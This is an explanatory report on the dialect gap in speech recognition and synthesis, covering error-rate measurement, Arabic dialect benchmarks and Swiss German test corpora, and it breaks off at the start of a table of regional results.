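# How speech recognition and speech synthesis perform across the dialects of a language

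## What is a dialect gap, and how is it measured?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and speech synthesis, or text-to-speech (TTS), turns text into speech. Both work better on the standard form of a language than on many of its dialects. The dialect gap is the size of this difference within a single system. For ASR, it is how much higher the error rate is on a dialect than on the standard variety. For TTS, it is how much lower listeners rate the synthetic voice in the dialect. The term was in use by 2023, when *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* was published. The size of a gap also depends on how it is measured, especially on which speech counts as dialect and which text counts as a correct transcript, and researchers do not always report these choices.

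### Dialect, accent and standard variety

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or a social group, and the term implies nothing about its rank. The standard variety is the form that schools teach and that newspapers and official documents use. *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for classifying dialects from recordings, distinguishes dialects, which can differ from the standard in vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation, from accents, which differ in pronunciation, intonation and rhythm. For example, a British speaker says "lift" where an American says "elevator", a difference in vocabulary that would remain even if the two sounded identical.

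Someone who speaks the standard language with an accent still uses its words and word order, so the expected transcript stays the same and only the sounds are unfamiliar to the system. A dialect can also differ in words and word order, which changes the transcript. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026), who built the Arab Voices benchmark from 31 Arabic speech datasets, warn that labels based on a speaker's country can confuse accent with dialect, which makes a system's errors hard to interpret.

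Many dialects exist mainly in speech. Some 450 million people natively speak a regional variety of Arabic. They learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written and broadcast form, mostly at school, and hardly anyone uses it for conversation. People in German-speaking Switzerland similarly speak in dialect and write in Standard German, according to Swissinfo's *English and other foreign languages on rise in Switzerland*. Swiss speakers use dialect among themselves whatever their education or class, so it is absent from print mainly because they already write in Standard German, not because it has low prestige. Such dialects give developers of speech systems little text to train on and often have no agreed spelling.

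### How a recogniser turns audio into text

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the steps of speech recognition. The system first cuts the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 3,000 frames, which its first layers condense to 1,500. A large neural network called the encoder then converts each frame into a list of numbers that represents its sound in context.

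A word in English conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames, but has only about five letters, and nothing in the recording marks which frames belong to which letter. The main types of recogniser differ in how they turn frames into letters.

A CTC recogniser (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification) assigns one character, or a blank, to every frame. A fixed rule then merges runs of the same character and deletes the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the word "dinner". If the frames read d, i, n, n, n, e, r, r, the rule produces "diner". With a blank among the n's, as in d, i, n, blank, n, e, r, r, it produces "dinner". Given the audio, the model treats its choice at each frame as independent of its choices at all the others:

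P(characters | audio) = p(a₁ | audio) × p(a₂ | audio) × … × p(a_T | audio)

A CTC model learns little about which letters or words usually follow one another. The usual remedy is to add a separate language model, which estimates how likely different word sequences are. This is hard for a dialect that people seldom write. Sullivan and colleagues ran their CTC models without a language model, and they name the shortage of suitable text in the target variety as the practical barrier.

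An encoder-decoder recogniser, such as Whisper, adds a second network that writes the transcript piece by piece. Each new piece depends on the audio and on everything written so far:

P(text | audio) = p(y₁ | audio) × p(y₂ | y₁, audio) × … × p(y_n | y₁ … y_(n−1), audio)

Such a decoder is a language model conditioned on sound, and it learns which word sequences are likely from the transcripts in its training data. This helps when a word is unclear, but it also biases the decoder towards the style of text that dominated those transcripts, so it can output a standard word that fits the sentence instead of the dialect word the speaker used.

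An LLM-based recogniser joins an audio encoder to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In the arrangement that *SpecASR* (2025) describes, the encoder compresses the speech into a form that the language model can take in alongside a text prompt, and the language model then writes the transcript. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that listed 86 models in March 2026, distinguishes these decoders from ordinary transformer decoders by their training. The architecture is the same, but the LLM decoders have already learned from large text collections and can work as text models on their own. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), an open-source family of recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, uses the label less strictly, calling one of its variants LLM-ASR because the decoder uses the same module as large language models. A comparison of "LLM-based" systems may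 therefore include quite different models.

It is unclear which type of model is best for a variety with little data. Jurafsky and Martin say that attention-based encoder-decoders are generally more accurate than CTC models, but two comparisons from November 2026 found the opposite. *PazaBench* (2026), which covers African languages, found that CTC and LLM-based models had nearly the same distribution of character errors, while encoder-decoders did much worse. The largest Omnilingual CTC model had a character error rate of 11%, against 9% for its LLM-based counterpart, but ran about 17 times as fast. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) fine-tuned a range of models and compared them by decoder. The median character error rate was 12.0% for CTC models, 14.8% for encoder-decoders and 17.8% for models with language-model decoders.

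The decoder may not be the reason, however. The developers of the CTC models in the second comparison also list more languages, at least 143 compared with at most 99 for the other models. The one pair of models with the same encoder but different decoders scored nearly the same before fine-tuning, 28.5% and 27.8%. The languages an encoder was trained on seem to matter more than the type of decoder, though nobody has yet repeated that paired test after fine-tuning.

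### Zero-shot use and fine-tuning

Developers can use a recogniser on a dialect it was not specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot use, or they can fine-tune it first by continuing its training on a smaller, targeted dataset. Fine-tuning suits models such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 particularly well. These models first learn from untranscribed audio by predicting masked stretches, and need transcripts only for fine-tuning. This is useful because recordings of many dialects are much easier to find than transcripts.

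A model labelled "zero-shot" in a results table may already have been trained on the dialect being tested. Sullivan and colleagues use the term for all 14 models they tested on Arabic, including SeamlessM4T, which officially supports Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, and Omnilingual, whose developers collected new recordings in 18 Arabic dialects. For those two models, the term can only mean that no one trained them further on the benchmark's own data. The benchmark also sets aside separate material, up to about five hours, for adapting a model to each dialect, so that others can measure what fine-tuning adds.

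### How synthesis runs the other way

Speech synthesis reverses recognition by turning text into speech. In their textbook's chapter on synthesis, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a modern system as a language model that generates audio instead of text. A codec first learns to represent speech as a sequence of discrete audio tokens from a fixed set. The user supplies a text and a recording of the desired voice, perhaps three seconds long. The language model takes both as tokens and predicts the audio tokens for the text in that voice, which the codec converts into a waveform. In synthesis, "zero-shot" usually means that the voice is new to the system, and a system that copies an unfamiliar voice may still be unable to speak that person's dialect. Researchers ask listeners to rate the speech, usually from 1 to 5, and report the average as a mean opinion score (MOS). A cheaper method, closed-loop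 scoring, feeds the synthetic speech to a recogniser and counts the errors, so the count also reflects any difficulty the recogniser has with the dialect.

### Two ways to write down dialect speech

A recogniser can transcribe dialect speech as spoken or render it in the standard language. For example, someone in Zurich might say "Ich ha geschter kei Ziit gha" ("I had no time yesterday"). A transcript of the spoken words would look roughly like that, though the spelling could vary. A Standard German rendering would be "Ich hatte gestern keine Zeit", which is closer to what a Swiss reader would expect in the minutes of a meeting.

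A system that writes Standard German for Swiss German speech has to translate as well as recognise words. Swiss German has no simple past tense, for example, so the system must turn the speaker's "ha … gha" (literally "have … had") into either "hatte" or "habe … gehabt", both of which are correct. The amount of translation varies from sentence to sentence, since many words differ only in sound and others have no cognate in Standard German.

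Training data can determine whether a model transcribes dialect speech in the dialect or in the standard language, even if nobody intended it. Whisper learned from internet videos with subtitles. Because Arabic subtitles are usually in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), Sullivan and colleagues suspect that its decoder favours MSA-like sentences even when the speaker uses dialect. They think this is less likely in MMS, a CTC model that learned mainly from translated religious texts. Both models treat Arabic as one language, so users cannot request dialect through the language setting. An evaluator who scores standard-language output against a dialect transcript, or the reverse, will count faithful renderings as mistakes.

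### Counting the errors

The usual measure of recognition is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program compares the system's output with a reference transcript, the text that a human made, and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. With S for substituted words, D for deleted words, I for inserted words and N for the number of words in the reference,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

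The character error rate (CER) applies the same calculation to characters, here including spaces. Evaluators usually remove punctuation and standardize some spellings before counting.

Suppose the reference is "the lift is out of order" and the recogniser writes "the left is out order". One word is wrong ("left" for "lift") and one is missing ("of"). The reference has six words, so the WER is 100 × (1 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 33%. In characters, the wrong word adds one substitution, and the missing word adds three deletions (two letters and a space). The reference has 24 characters, so the CER is 100 × 4 / 24, or 17%. In the WER, "left" counts as much as a completely wrong word, but in the CER it adds only one character error, so the CER penalises spelling variation less.

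Now suppose the recogniser gets the sentence right but then adds "out of order" five more times. Every reference word is correct, but the 15 inserted words give a WER of 100 × 15 / 6, or 250%. The CER is 271%, since each repeat adds 13 characters. A system that wrote nothing would score 100% on both measures. Sullivan and colleagues found that the smaller "turbo" version of Whisper had a WER above 200% on some Arabic dialects, with long, poor outputs that suggest it did not stop generating when it should have. A few such outputs can dominate an average. If nine sentences score 20% and a tenth of the same length scores 250%, the mean is 43%, which is far from the score of any of the ten.

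WER can also penalize a correct translation, as the Swiss sentence shows. If the reference is "Ich hatte gestern keine Zeit" and the output is "Ich habe gestern keine Zeit gehabt", the output is correct but has one substitution and one insertion against a five-word reference, a WER of 40%. Some of any gap measured this way comes from differences between acceptable translations.

The gap between a system's error rates on the standard variety and on a dialect can be absolute or relative. Suppose one system's error rate rises from 5% on the standard to 15% on a dialect, and another's rises from 30% to 40%. Both have a gap of 10 percentage points, but the first makes three times as many errors on the dialect and the second only a third more. *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for language processing across dialects, uses a relative gap, dividing the drop in performance by the baseline score.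 Either kind of gap is hard to interpret without the two rates used to calculate it.

The recordings also have to be comparable. Jurafsky and Martin list rough error rates for American English from 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers and 11% on calls between family members, an eightfold range with no intended change of dialect. In Arabic, Sullivan and colleagues found that broadcast and read-aloud datasets are mostly MSA, while telephone conversations are mostly dialect and tend to have poorer sound. Subtracting the error rate on news from the error rate on phone calls therefore combines the effects of dialect, the telephone line and the difference between reading aloud and conversation.

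### What one score per language leaves out

Developers often report a single error rate for a language, which can look respectable even when the system performs poorly on a dialect. If 90% of the test material is in the standard variety, with a WER of 8%, and 10% is in a dialect, with a WER of 58%, the overall WER is 13%.

Some test sets contain no dialect speech. The Arabic portion of FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test set, consists of MSA sentences that Egyptian speakers read aloud. A good score on it shows that a system can recognize MSA in an Egyptian accent, but not how well it would handle an Egyptian's everyday speech, let alone a Moroccan's.

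Splitting a recogniser's score by region can reveal differences between groups of speakers. When Feng and colleagues did this for Mandarin, error rates were consistently lower for speakers of the standard than for speakers of regional varieties. In German, recognition was better for speakers from most of Germany than for Austrian and Swiss speakers. But the German recordings come from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read prepared sentences. The Swiss speakers were therefore probably reading Standard German with a Swiss accent, which is an easier test than Swiss German itself.

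The error rate for a dialect is also an average, and it can hide differences within the dialect. In the Arab Voices results, one recogniser's error rate on Gulf Arabic was about twice as high for Emirati speakers as for Kuwaitis. Shim and Plank (2024), in *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?*, tested an earlier speech-to-text model on Italian dialects and found that its performance varied widely within a single dialect category. Error tended to be lower for local varieties closer to the one the model handled best (a correlation of −0.5), which they attributed to a bias towards varieties that resemble the standard. Adding geographical information also improved their predictions for untested places, so at least part of the variation within a dialect is geographical.

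## How much worse do recognisers do on Arabic dialects than on Modern Standard Arabic?

The best open recognisers get about one word in ten wrong on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). On dialects, their lowest error rates range from about a quarter of words for Levantine to more than four fifths for Hassaniyya, the Arabic of Mauritania. These figures come from Arab Voices, a benchmark on which Sullivan and colleagues tested 14 models on MSA and 14 dialects. The commercial systems of late 2026 are much more accurate, but Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) found in *Sada-ASR* that the best of them still make about three times as many errors on dialects as on MSA. Some of the difference comes from the recordings rather than the dialects, and that share varies by dialect.

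### What is in Arab Voices

Sullivan and colleagues searched public repositories and research papers for transcribed Arabic speech, with a cutoff of September 2025, and found 31 datasets. Some label speech by country and others by broad area, such as "Gulf", so the researchers relabelled the recordings with international language codes and, where they could, a region. They left out of the tests any speech whose label, such as "Maghrebi" (North African), could fit several dialects. They found no datasets for 13 varieties, including Omani and Chadian Arabic, and too little Libyan speech to use.

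Most of the transcribed speech is MSA. The table gives the hours that the researchers list for the main corpora.

| Kind of speech | Corpora and hours |
|---|---|
| Broadcast and online video, mostly MSA | QASR 1,915; MGB-2 1,148; GALE 973; MASC 518 |
| Recitation and reading aloud, MSA or Classical Arabic | Quran recitation 796; Common Voice 58; FLEURS 8 |
| Broadcast and online video, mostly dialect | SADA (Saudi) 438; MGB-5 (Moroccan) 54; Casablanca (several countries) 14; MGB-3 (Egyptian) 12 |
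| Telephone calls and other conversation | Gulf calls 98; Iraqi calls 40; CALLHOME (Egyptian) 17; ArzEn (Egyptian and English) 11; Yemeni conversations 5 |
| Small Tunisian collections | LINTO 1.4; TARIC 0.9 |

Some of these figures exceed the hours of distinct audio. The Gulf corpus holds about 47 hours of calls, and its figure is probably higher because the researchers separated the two speakers in each call. MGB-5 holds 13 hours, but four annotators transcribed each recording, which would explain the figure of 54.

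The training material includes 3,952 hours of MSA, 117 of Najdi (central Saudi Arabia), 40 of Moroccan, half an hour of Algerian and no Hassaniyya. The figure of 427 hours for Egyptian is probably a misprint for about 43, because it would mean that Egyptian utterances average more than a minute, while those of most other dialects last a few seconds.

For most varieties, the researchers then put together about an hour of test speech, from several corpora where possible. Where a corpus already had an official test portion, they kept it for testing. They also set aside up to an hour of development speech for tuning systems before the final test. Sudanese is an exception, with only 127 test utterances, or about six minutes.

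### The lowest error rate for each variety

The table shows the lowest word error rate (WER) and the lowest character error rate (CER) that any of the 14 models reached on each variety. The two often come from different models. All scores are zero-shot.

| Variety | Lowest WER (%) | Model with the lowest WER | Lowest CER (%) | Main source of the test speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 10.2 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 4.2 | YouTube |
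| Levantine | 23.5 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 9.0 | YouTube, TV drama |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 28.8 | Qwen3-Omni | 22.2 | Conversations |
| Sanaani (Yemen) | 34.6 | Qwen3-Omni | 20.6 | Conversations |
| Egyptian | 34.8 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 19.4 | YouTube |
| Sudanese | 36.0 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 14.9 | Not stated |
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | 46.9 | Qwen3-Omni | 26.7 | Saudi broadcasts |
| Hijazi (western Saudi Arabia) | 53.5 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 29.7 | Saudi broadcasts |
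| Gulf | 53.7 | Qwen3-Omni | 33.4 | Telephone, TV drama |
| Iraqi | 71.2 | Qwen3-Omni | 62.3 | Telephone |
| Tunisian | 74.3 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 39.3 | Mixed collections |
| Northern Iraqi | 75.5 | Qwen3-Omni | 53.9 | Telephone |
| Algerian | 78.0 | Omnilingual CTC-7B | 37.2 | TV drama |
| Moroccan | 79.7 | Omnilingual CTC-3B | 45.6 | YouTube |
| Hassaniyya (Mauritania) | 83.2 | Omnilingual LLM-7B | 42.2 | TV drama |

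No model is best on every variety of Arabic. The largest LLM-based Omnilingual model leads on MSA and six dialects, and Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model from Alibaba that accepts audio, leads on six others. CTC models lead on Algerian and Moroccan. Qwen3-Omni is the best model for both Yemeni dialects, but its WER on Egyptian is 68.6%, about twice that of the leader. SeamlessM4T officially supports Moroccan, yet its WER there is 86.2%, higher than that of every Omnilingual CTC model.

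Taking the lowest of 14 scores also makes the dialects look somewhat easier than they are for a user, who has to choose one model in advance. Someone who chose the largest LLM-based Omnilingual model for its MSA score would get a WER of 10% on MSA, 86% on Algerian and 104% on Moroccan.

The dialects rank differently by character error rate (CER) than by word error rate (WER). Iraqi has a lower WER than Moroccan (71% against 80%) but a much higher CER (62% against 46%). Many of the wrong words in Moroccan must be nearly right, and some may only be spelled differently, since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. On the Iraqi telephone calls, the models got most of the characters wrong as well.

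### When the output does not stop

Whisper turbo has a WER above 200% on five of the 14 dialects, reaching 368% on Northern Iraqi. The full-size version, large-v3, stays below 200% on all 14 but exceeds 100% on nine.

In a Sudanese Arabic example from *What Is in a WER?* (2026), the speaker says eight words and Whisper turbo writes 77, alternating between "no" and "yes", which gives a WER of about 960%. Whisper large-v3 transcribes the same clip as "subscribe to the channel", a phrase that probably comes from its training data. *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025) attributes such stock phrases to subtitled YouTube videos, which often end in music or silence.

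Whisper's decoder stops only when it produces a marker that ends the transcript. When the audio gives it little guidance, it continues with text that is likely given what it has already written, and a repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) measured this with 1,440 clips in which a known unit of speech recurs a known number of times. In its worst 5% of cases, the turbo model wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained, while large-v3 was still accurate at the same percentile. This may be partly because turbo has 4 decoder layers and large-v3 has 32. A CTC recogniser cannot keep adding text indefinitely, because it writes at most one character per frame of audio. Across all dialects, the five CTC models in Arab Voices have only one score above 100%, which is 114%.

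LLM-based models can also produce far more text than was spoken, and WER doesn't always show it. Qwen3-Omni has a WER of 247% on Tunisian. On Sudanese its WER is only 40%, but its CER is 1,630%, probably because its output includes one or more very long strings without spaces, each of which counts as one wrong word but thousands of wrong characters.

Dialect is only one cause of these scores, and perhaps not the main one. The Najdi and Hijazi tests in Arab Voices come entirely from SADA, a corpus of Saudi broadcasts. *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* (Wang, Alhmoud and Alqurishi, 2024) reports earlier tests of the same two Whisper versions on SADA's test set.

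| Model | Najdi WER, Wang and colleagues | Najdi WER, Arab Voices | Hijazi WER, Wang and colleagues | Hijazi WER, Arab Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 48.6% | 113.9% | 50.0% | 105.9% |
| Whisper turbo | 52.4% | 173.4% | 54.4% | 191.2% |

The clips may differ, but a difference this large probably comes from how each team ran the models. OpenAI's program for Whisper retries when the output is repetitive, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that much of the software companies use to run the model does not. The Whisper scores above 100% are therefore a poor measure of the dialect gap, but they show what can happen to dialect speakers when a developer runs Whisper without safeguards.

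Scoring rules also affect the result. When a system repeated a phrase of up to three words more than ten times in a row, Khaled and colleagues kept only ten copies. This lowered the WER of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe from 20.0% to 16.1%, and that of Whisper large-v3 from 28.9% to 26.6%.

### Differences inside one label

The best WER on Gulf Arabic, which includes the speech of several countries, is 53.7%. For Kuwaiti speakers the best WER is 19.5% and the best CER 4.8%, while for Emirati speakers they are 45.7% and 15.7%. Since both groups score better than Gulf as a whole, the rest of the hour of Gulf speech, most of it telephone speech, must be harder to recognise. The gap between Kuwaiti and Emirati speakers also varies with the recordings used. On the development recordings, the best WER is 33.7% for Kuwaitis and 43.1% for Emiratis, a gap of 9 points instead of 26.

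The Levantine scores vary even more, from 11.2% for Syria to 21.6% for Lebanon, 27.2% for Jordan and 45.6% for Palestine. The Syrian score is suspiciously close to the MSA score, but in October 2026 Khaled and colleagues found Syrian to be the second-hardest of eight dialects for most systems. More than half of the Levantine test comes from MASC, a YouTube corpus with many Syrian recordings. An automatic measure of how dialectal a text is places most of MASC close to MSA, so some of its "Syrian" speech is probably Syrians speaking MSA.

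Arab Voices also has a separate group of recordings from Damascus, on which 12 of the 14 models have a WER between 47.9% and 49.4%. These models differ widely on almost everything else, so the similar scores are probably due to faults in the reference transcripts, for example in how they divide or spell words. Their CER is only 13% to 14%, which fits this explanation.

### How much of the gap comes from the recordings

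The MSA test hour is not studio speech, since about 0.8 of it comes from YouTube and most of the rest from people reading aloud. Sullivan and colleagues estimated sound quality with an automatic measure that runs from 1 to 4.5. The YouTube corpus averaged 2.3, the Gulf and Iraqi telephone calls 2.0, and the Saudi broadcasts 1.8. These estimates suggest only a modest difference, though the researchers found that they did not consistently match a human listener's judgement. The estimates also don't measure speaking style, and people talk faster and less carefully in private calls than they do for an audience.

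Telephone speech could explain a good part of the gap for Gulf and Iraqi Arabic, but not for Moroccan. Most of the Egyptian and Moroccan test speech comes from MGB-3 and MGB-5, two similarly built collections of YouTube videos balanced across genres, yet the best WER is 35% on the Egyptian test and 80% on the Moroccan one. The best WERs on the Algerian and Hassaniyya tests, which are mostly television drama, are 78% and 83%.

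The Tunisian results show how misleading a single test can be. SeamlessM4T has a WER of 17% on the development set, which is a few minutes of YouTube video. On the test set, which comes from two other collections, its WER is 81%, and the lowest of any model is 74%.

Wang and colleagues argue that this makes comparing dialects across datasets unsound, so they compared varieties within SADA. All 14 system configurations they tested in 2024 had their lowest error rate on MSA. The best one, a CTC model from Nvidia with a separate language model, had a WER of 19% on MSA, 36% on Najdi, 37% on Hijazi, 41% on Egyptian and 48% on Gulf Arabic. Its WER was 38% on clean recordings and 49% on noisy ones, so noise added 11 points, while moving from MSA to a dialect added 17 to 29. The MSA passages in a television programme may be more formal and better rehearsed than the dialect ones, so this comparison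 does not completely isolate the effect of dialect.

Talafha, El-Shangiti and colleagues (2024), in *Casablanca*, kept the kind of recording constant across dialects. Fifteen native speakers chose episodes of television series on YouTube that represented the speech of their countries. A team of 27 annotators, at least two per dialect, then transcribed 48 hours from eight countries. They selected clear passages with a single speaker, spelled words as they would in everyday writing, and checked one another's work. Casablanca has no MSA test, but it shows how the dialects compare with one another. After light standardisation of the text, Whisper large-v3 had these error rates:

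| Country | WER (%) | CER (%) | Words per second | Passages that mix in French or English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 39.7 | 13.5 | 1.3 | 52 |
| Egypt | 49.0 | 19.9 | 2.9 | 72 |
| Palestine | 50.2 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 50 |
| United Arab Emirates | 52.9 | 20.4 | 2.4 | 59 |
| Yemen | 59.5 | 23.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Morocco | 83.1 | 42.1 | 3.2 | 598 |
| Algeria | 84.1 | 40.0 | 2.7 | 586 |
| Mauritania | 85.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 | 36 |

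The three North-West African dialects have much higher error rates than the rest, as they do in Arab Voices. Fast speech and French words may account for some of the errors in Moroccan and Algerian. Whisper had a WER of about 91% on the passages that mix languages, and it wrote none of the foreign words in Latin script. But Mauritanian has the highest error rate of all, even though its speech is slow in this corpus and contains little French or English. For Mauritanian at least, the errors seem to come from the dialect itself, or from how little of it was in the models' training data.

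The large North African disadvantage almost disappeared in *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark covering 17 dialects. It used newly recorded speech so that no model could have trained on it. In each community, a local coordinator chose pictures of things such as food, clothing and festivals, and native speakers described them through a Telegram bot, producing about 50 minutes of speech per dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had the lowest overall WER of 12 systems, at 35%. It scored 36% on Gulf dialects and 35% on those of Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. Whisper large-v3 scored 47% and 50% on the same two groups.

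In an earlier evaluation, GPT-4o-transcribe had a WER of 71% on Casablanca, about twice its WER on Almieyar, although the two tests do not cover the same dialects or use the same scoring. The style of speech probably explains much of this difference. A person describing a picture into a phone speaks alone, on a known subject, and probably more carefully than actors playing a quarrel.

Almieyar's reference transcripts began as the output of a recogniser, which speakers corrected and coordinators reviewed, so some machine wording may remain and make the systems look more accurate than they are. Ghahroodi and colleagues also mention about 50 minutes of recording per speaker, the same amount they collected per dialect, so the results for some dialects may come from very few speakers. That could explain why GPT-4o-transcribe has its highest error rate, 50%, on Egyptian, which has more speech data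 than most dialects. The benchmark also has no MSA recordings made in the same way, so it cannot measure the gap between the dialects and MSA.

The evidence shows that recognisers do worse on Arabic dialects than on MSA, but by less than the most extreme figures suggest. Within one corpus, the error rate on dialect is about twice that on MSA. The error rates of 70% to 85% on Iraqi and North African speech come from telephone calls and informal talk, and the same dialects can be much easier to recognise when people speak deliberately.

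### The public leaderboard

Wang and colleagues opened their leaderboard for open Arabic recognisers in December 2024 with five test sets, and an Nvidia model led with an average WER of 25.7%. A sixth test set, taken from the Casablanca dataset, has since raised the averages. Without its language model, the Nvidia model's average WER rose from 27.5% on five sets to 34.7% on six.

In July 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere (2026) announced that its model Cohere Transcribe Arabic led the open models with an average of 25.9%, ahead of Omnilingual at 28.3% and Whisper large-v3 at 36.9%. By 10 October 2026 the best entry was Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo, with 23.2%. Developers have since published lower averages for their own models, including 20.9% for Falcon-ASR and 17.2% for Sada-ASR. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the maintainers changed the scoring on 27 July 2026 without rescoring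 older entries, and most developers do not state which version they used.

The average is also a poor guide to dialect performance. Audar's model has a WER of 8% on Common Voice and 47% on Casablanca. Wang and colleagues count 25 dialects in Common Voice, but its volunteers read MSA sentences, so the test measures accents more than dialects. Another of the six sets is broadcast speech, which is mostly MSA, and the model's WER on it is 11%.

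A system that ranks high on the leaderboard may not rank as high on new recordings. When Khaled and colleagues tested 12 systems on a private collection, Cohere's model came last, with an overall WER of 29.1%, behind the much older Whisper large-v3 at 26.6%. One possible reason is that developers can tune models to public test sets, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

### The systems of late 2026

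The private collection contains 120 hours of MSA and eight dialects from Egypt, the Gulf and the Levant. Khaled and colleagues ran most of the systems on 13 October 2026. The table gives the WER of four of these systems, in per cent.

| Variety | Sada-ASR | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| Egyptian | 9.5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 28.1 |
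| Kuwaiti | 14.3 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| Saudi | 14.7 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 31.1 |
| Qatari | 15.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Omani | 16.1 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 33.9 |
| Emirati | 18.6 | 20.2 | 24.9 | 37.2 |
| Syrian | 20.2 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 39.6 |
| Lebanese | 25.0 | 23.1 | 31.7 | 45.4 |
| Average of the eight dialects | 16.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 34.8 |

The gap between dialects and MSA has narrowed in percentage points but widened in relative terms. Whisper, which dates from 2023, has an average dialect WER 20 points above its MSA score, while the difference is 11 points for Sada-ASR and Microsoft's system. Whisper makes 2.4 times as many errors on dialects as on MSA, compared with 2.6 times for Microsoft's system and 3.0 times for Sada-ASR. The newer systems make fewer errors than Whisper on both, but the reduction is proportionally larger on MSA.

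The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers work for EchoNova, which makes Sada-ASR. The scoring also counts it as an error when Microsoft's system writes a number in digits and the reference transcript spells it out. On clips without numbers or English words, Sada-ASR's overall lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.7. On Lebanese, Sada-ASR does worse than Microsoft's system, mainly because it tends to replace dialect forms with MSA ones and leave out short words.

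These caveats matter less for the dialect gap, since all 12 systems, from ten developers, do worse on every dialect than on MSA. The larger limitation is that the collection has no North-West African, Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni speech, so it leaves out every variety with a best WER above 70% in Arab Voices. The closest available evidence on these varieties is from the leaderboard's Casablanca set, which includes Moroccan, Algerian and Mauritanian speech. Sada-ASR's WER there is 41.7%, against 71.8% for Whisper large-v3, but these are averages over eight countries. Khaled and colleagues do not report Sada-ASR's results on Moroccan or Algerian alone.

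## How well is Swiss German recognised, and can the published figures be trusted?

The lowest published word error rate for Swiss German is 12%, from a 2024 test in which speakers put written sentences into their own dialect. On broadcasts, podcasts and conversations, the published rates for good systems are mostly between 17% and 37%. Akeret (2026), an independent researcher, argued in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* that the best scores are inflated because the training data resemble the tests too closely. He also argued that nearly half of his own system's measured errors are acceptable translations. This second point is well founded, although the exact share is uncertain. His argument about the training data is weaker, because at most one of the three systems he criticises may have been trained on the data used to test it.

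### Swiss German in, Standard German out

The roughly five million speakers of Swiss German write mostly in Standard German, so most developers build recognisers that turn dialect speech directly into Standard German text. Whisper has no setting for Swiss German, so researchers select German, and the model outputs Standard German.

*SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), which presents a corpus of Swiss German podcasts, illustrates why few developers aim for dialect text. It compares automatic transcripts of 100 random clips with manual ones. The WER was 30% for Standard German output and 64% for Swiss German output, and the paper attributes the higher figure mainly to Swiss German's lack of a standard spelling.

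Because WER penalises correct rewordings, many researchers also report BLEU, a score from machine translation. It runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that more of the output's short word sequences occur in the reference. BLEU also penalises valid rewordings, because it usually compares the output with a single reference.

### The same sentences in seven dialects

Developers had almost no public training data for Swiss German before 2021, according to *Swiss German Speech to Text system evaluation* (2022). The largest public corpus in 2023 was *STT4SG-350* (Plüss, Deriu and colleagues, 2023), with 343 hours of speech from 316 people. The researchers collected it with a web app that displayed a Standard German sentence, which the participant translated into dialect and spoke aloud. The displayed sentence became the reference transcript. They estimate that this method costs between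 a quarter and a sixth as much as transcribing existing recordings.

The researchers divided German-speaking Switzerland into seven dialect regions, starting from a statistical grouping based on 350 features of sound, vocabulary and grammar. They collected similar amounts of speech in each region, although the Zurich region has about 16 times as many German speakers as Valais, an Alpine canton in the south.

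The test set contains 3,515 sentences, two thirds from newspapers and one third from parliamentary minutes. Speakers from each region recorded all of them, which gives 24,605 recordings, or 34 hours. None of the test speakers or test sentences appear in the training data. Since the sentences are identical, differences between regions cannot come from the topic or difficulty of the text, but they can still come from the individual speakers. Only 76 people recorded the test set, and those from Valais were all women, although preliminary experiments showed no significant effect of gender on error rates.

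The test is easier than conversation because participants spoke single prepared sentences, and someone translating a written sentence may stay closer to Standard German than in everyday talk. Plüss and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expected their recogniser to do much worse on spontaneous speech. The corpus also contains little or nothing from some strong dialects with few speakers, such as those of parts of the canton of Fribourg.

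### How much the regions differ

In *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications*, Timmel, Paonessa and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper large-v2 on this test set before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 502 hours of Swiss German sentences from three corpora, 406 hours of Swiss television that Whisper had transcribed, and 125 hours of Standard German. The table gives the WER by region, in per cent, and includes XLS-R, an older model from the wav2vec 2.0 family that researchers fine-tuned on Swiss German in 2022.

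| Region | Whisper large-v2, zero-shot | XLS-R, fine-tuned | Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned | Whisper's gain from fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
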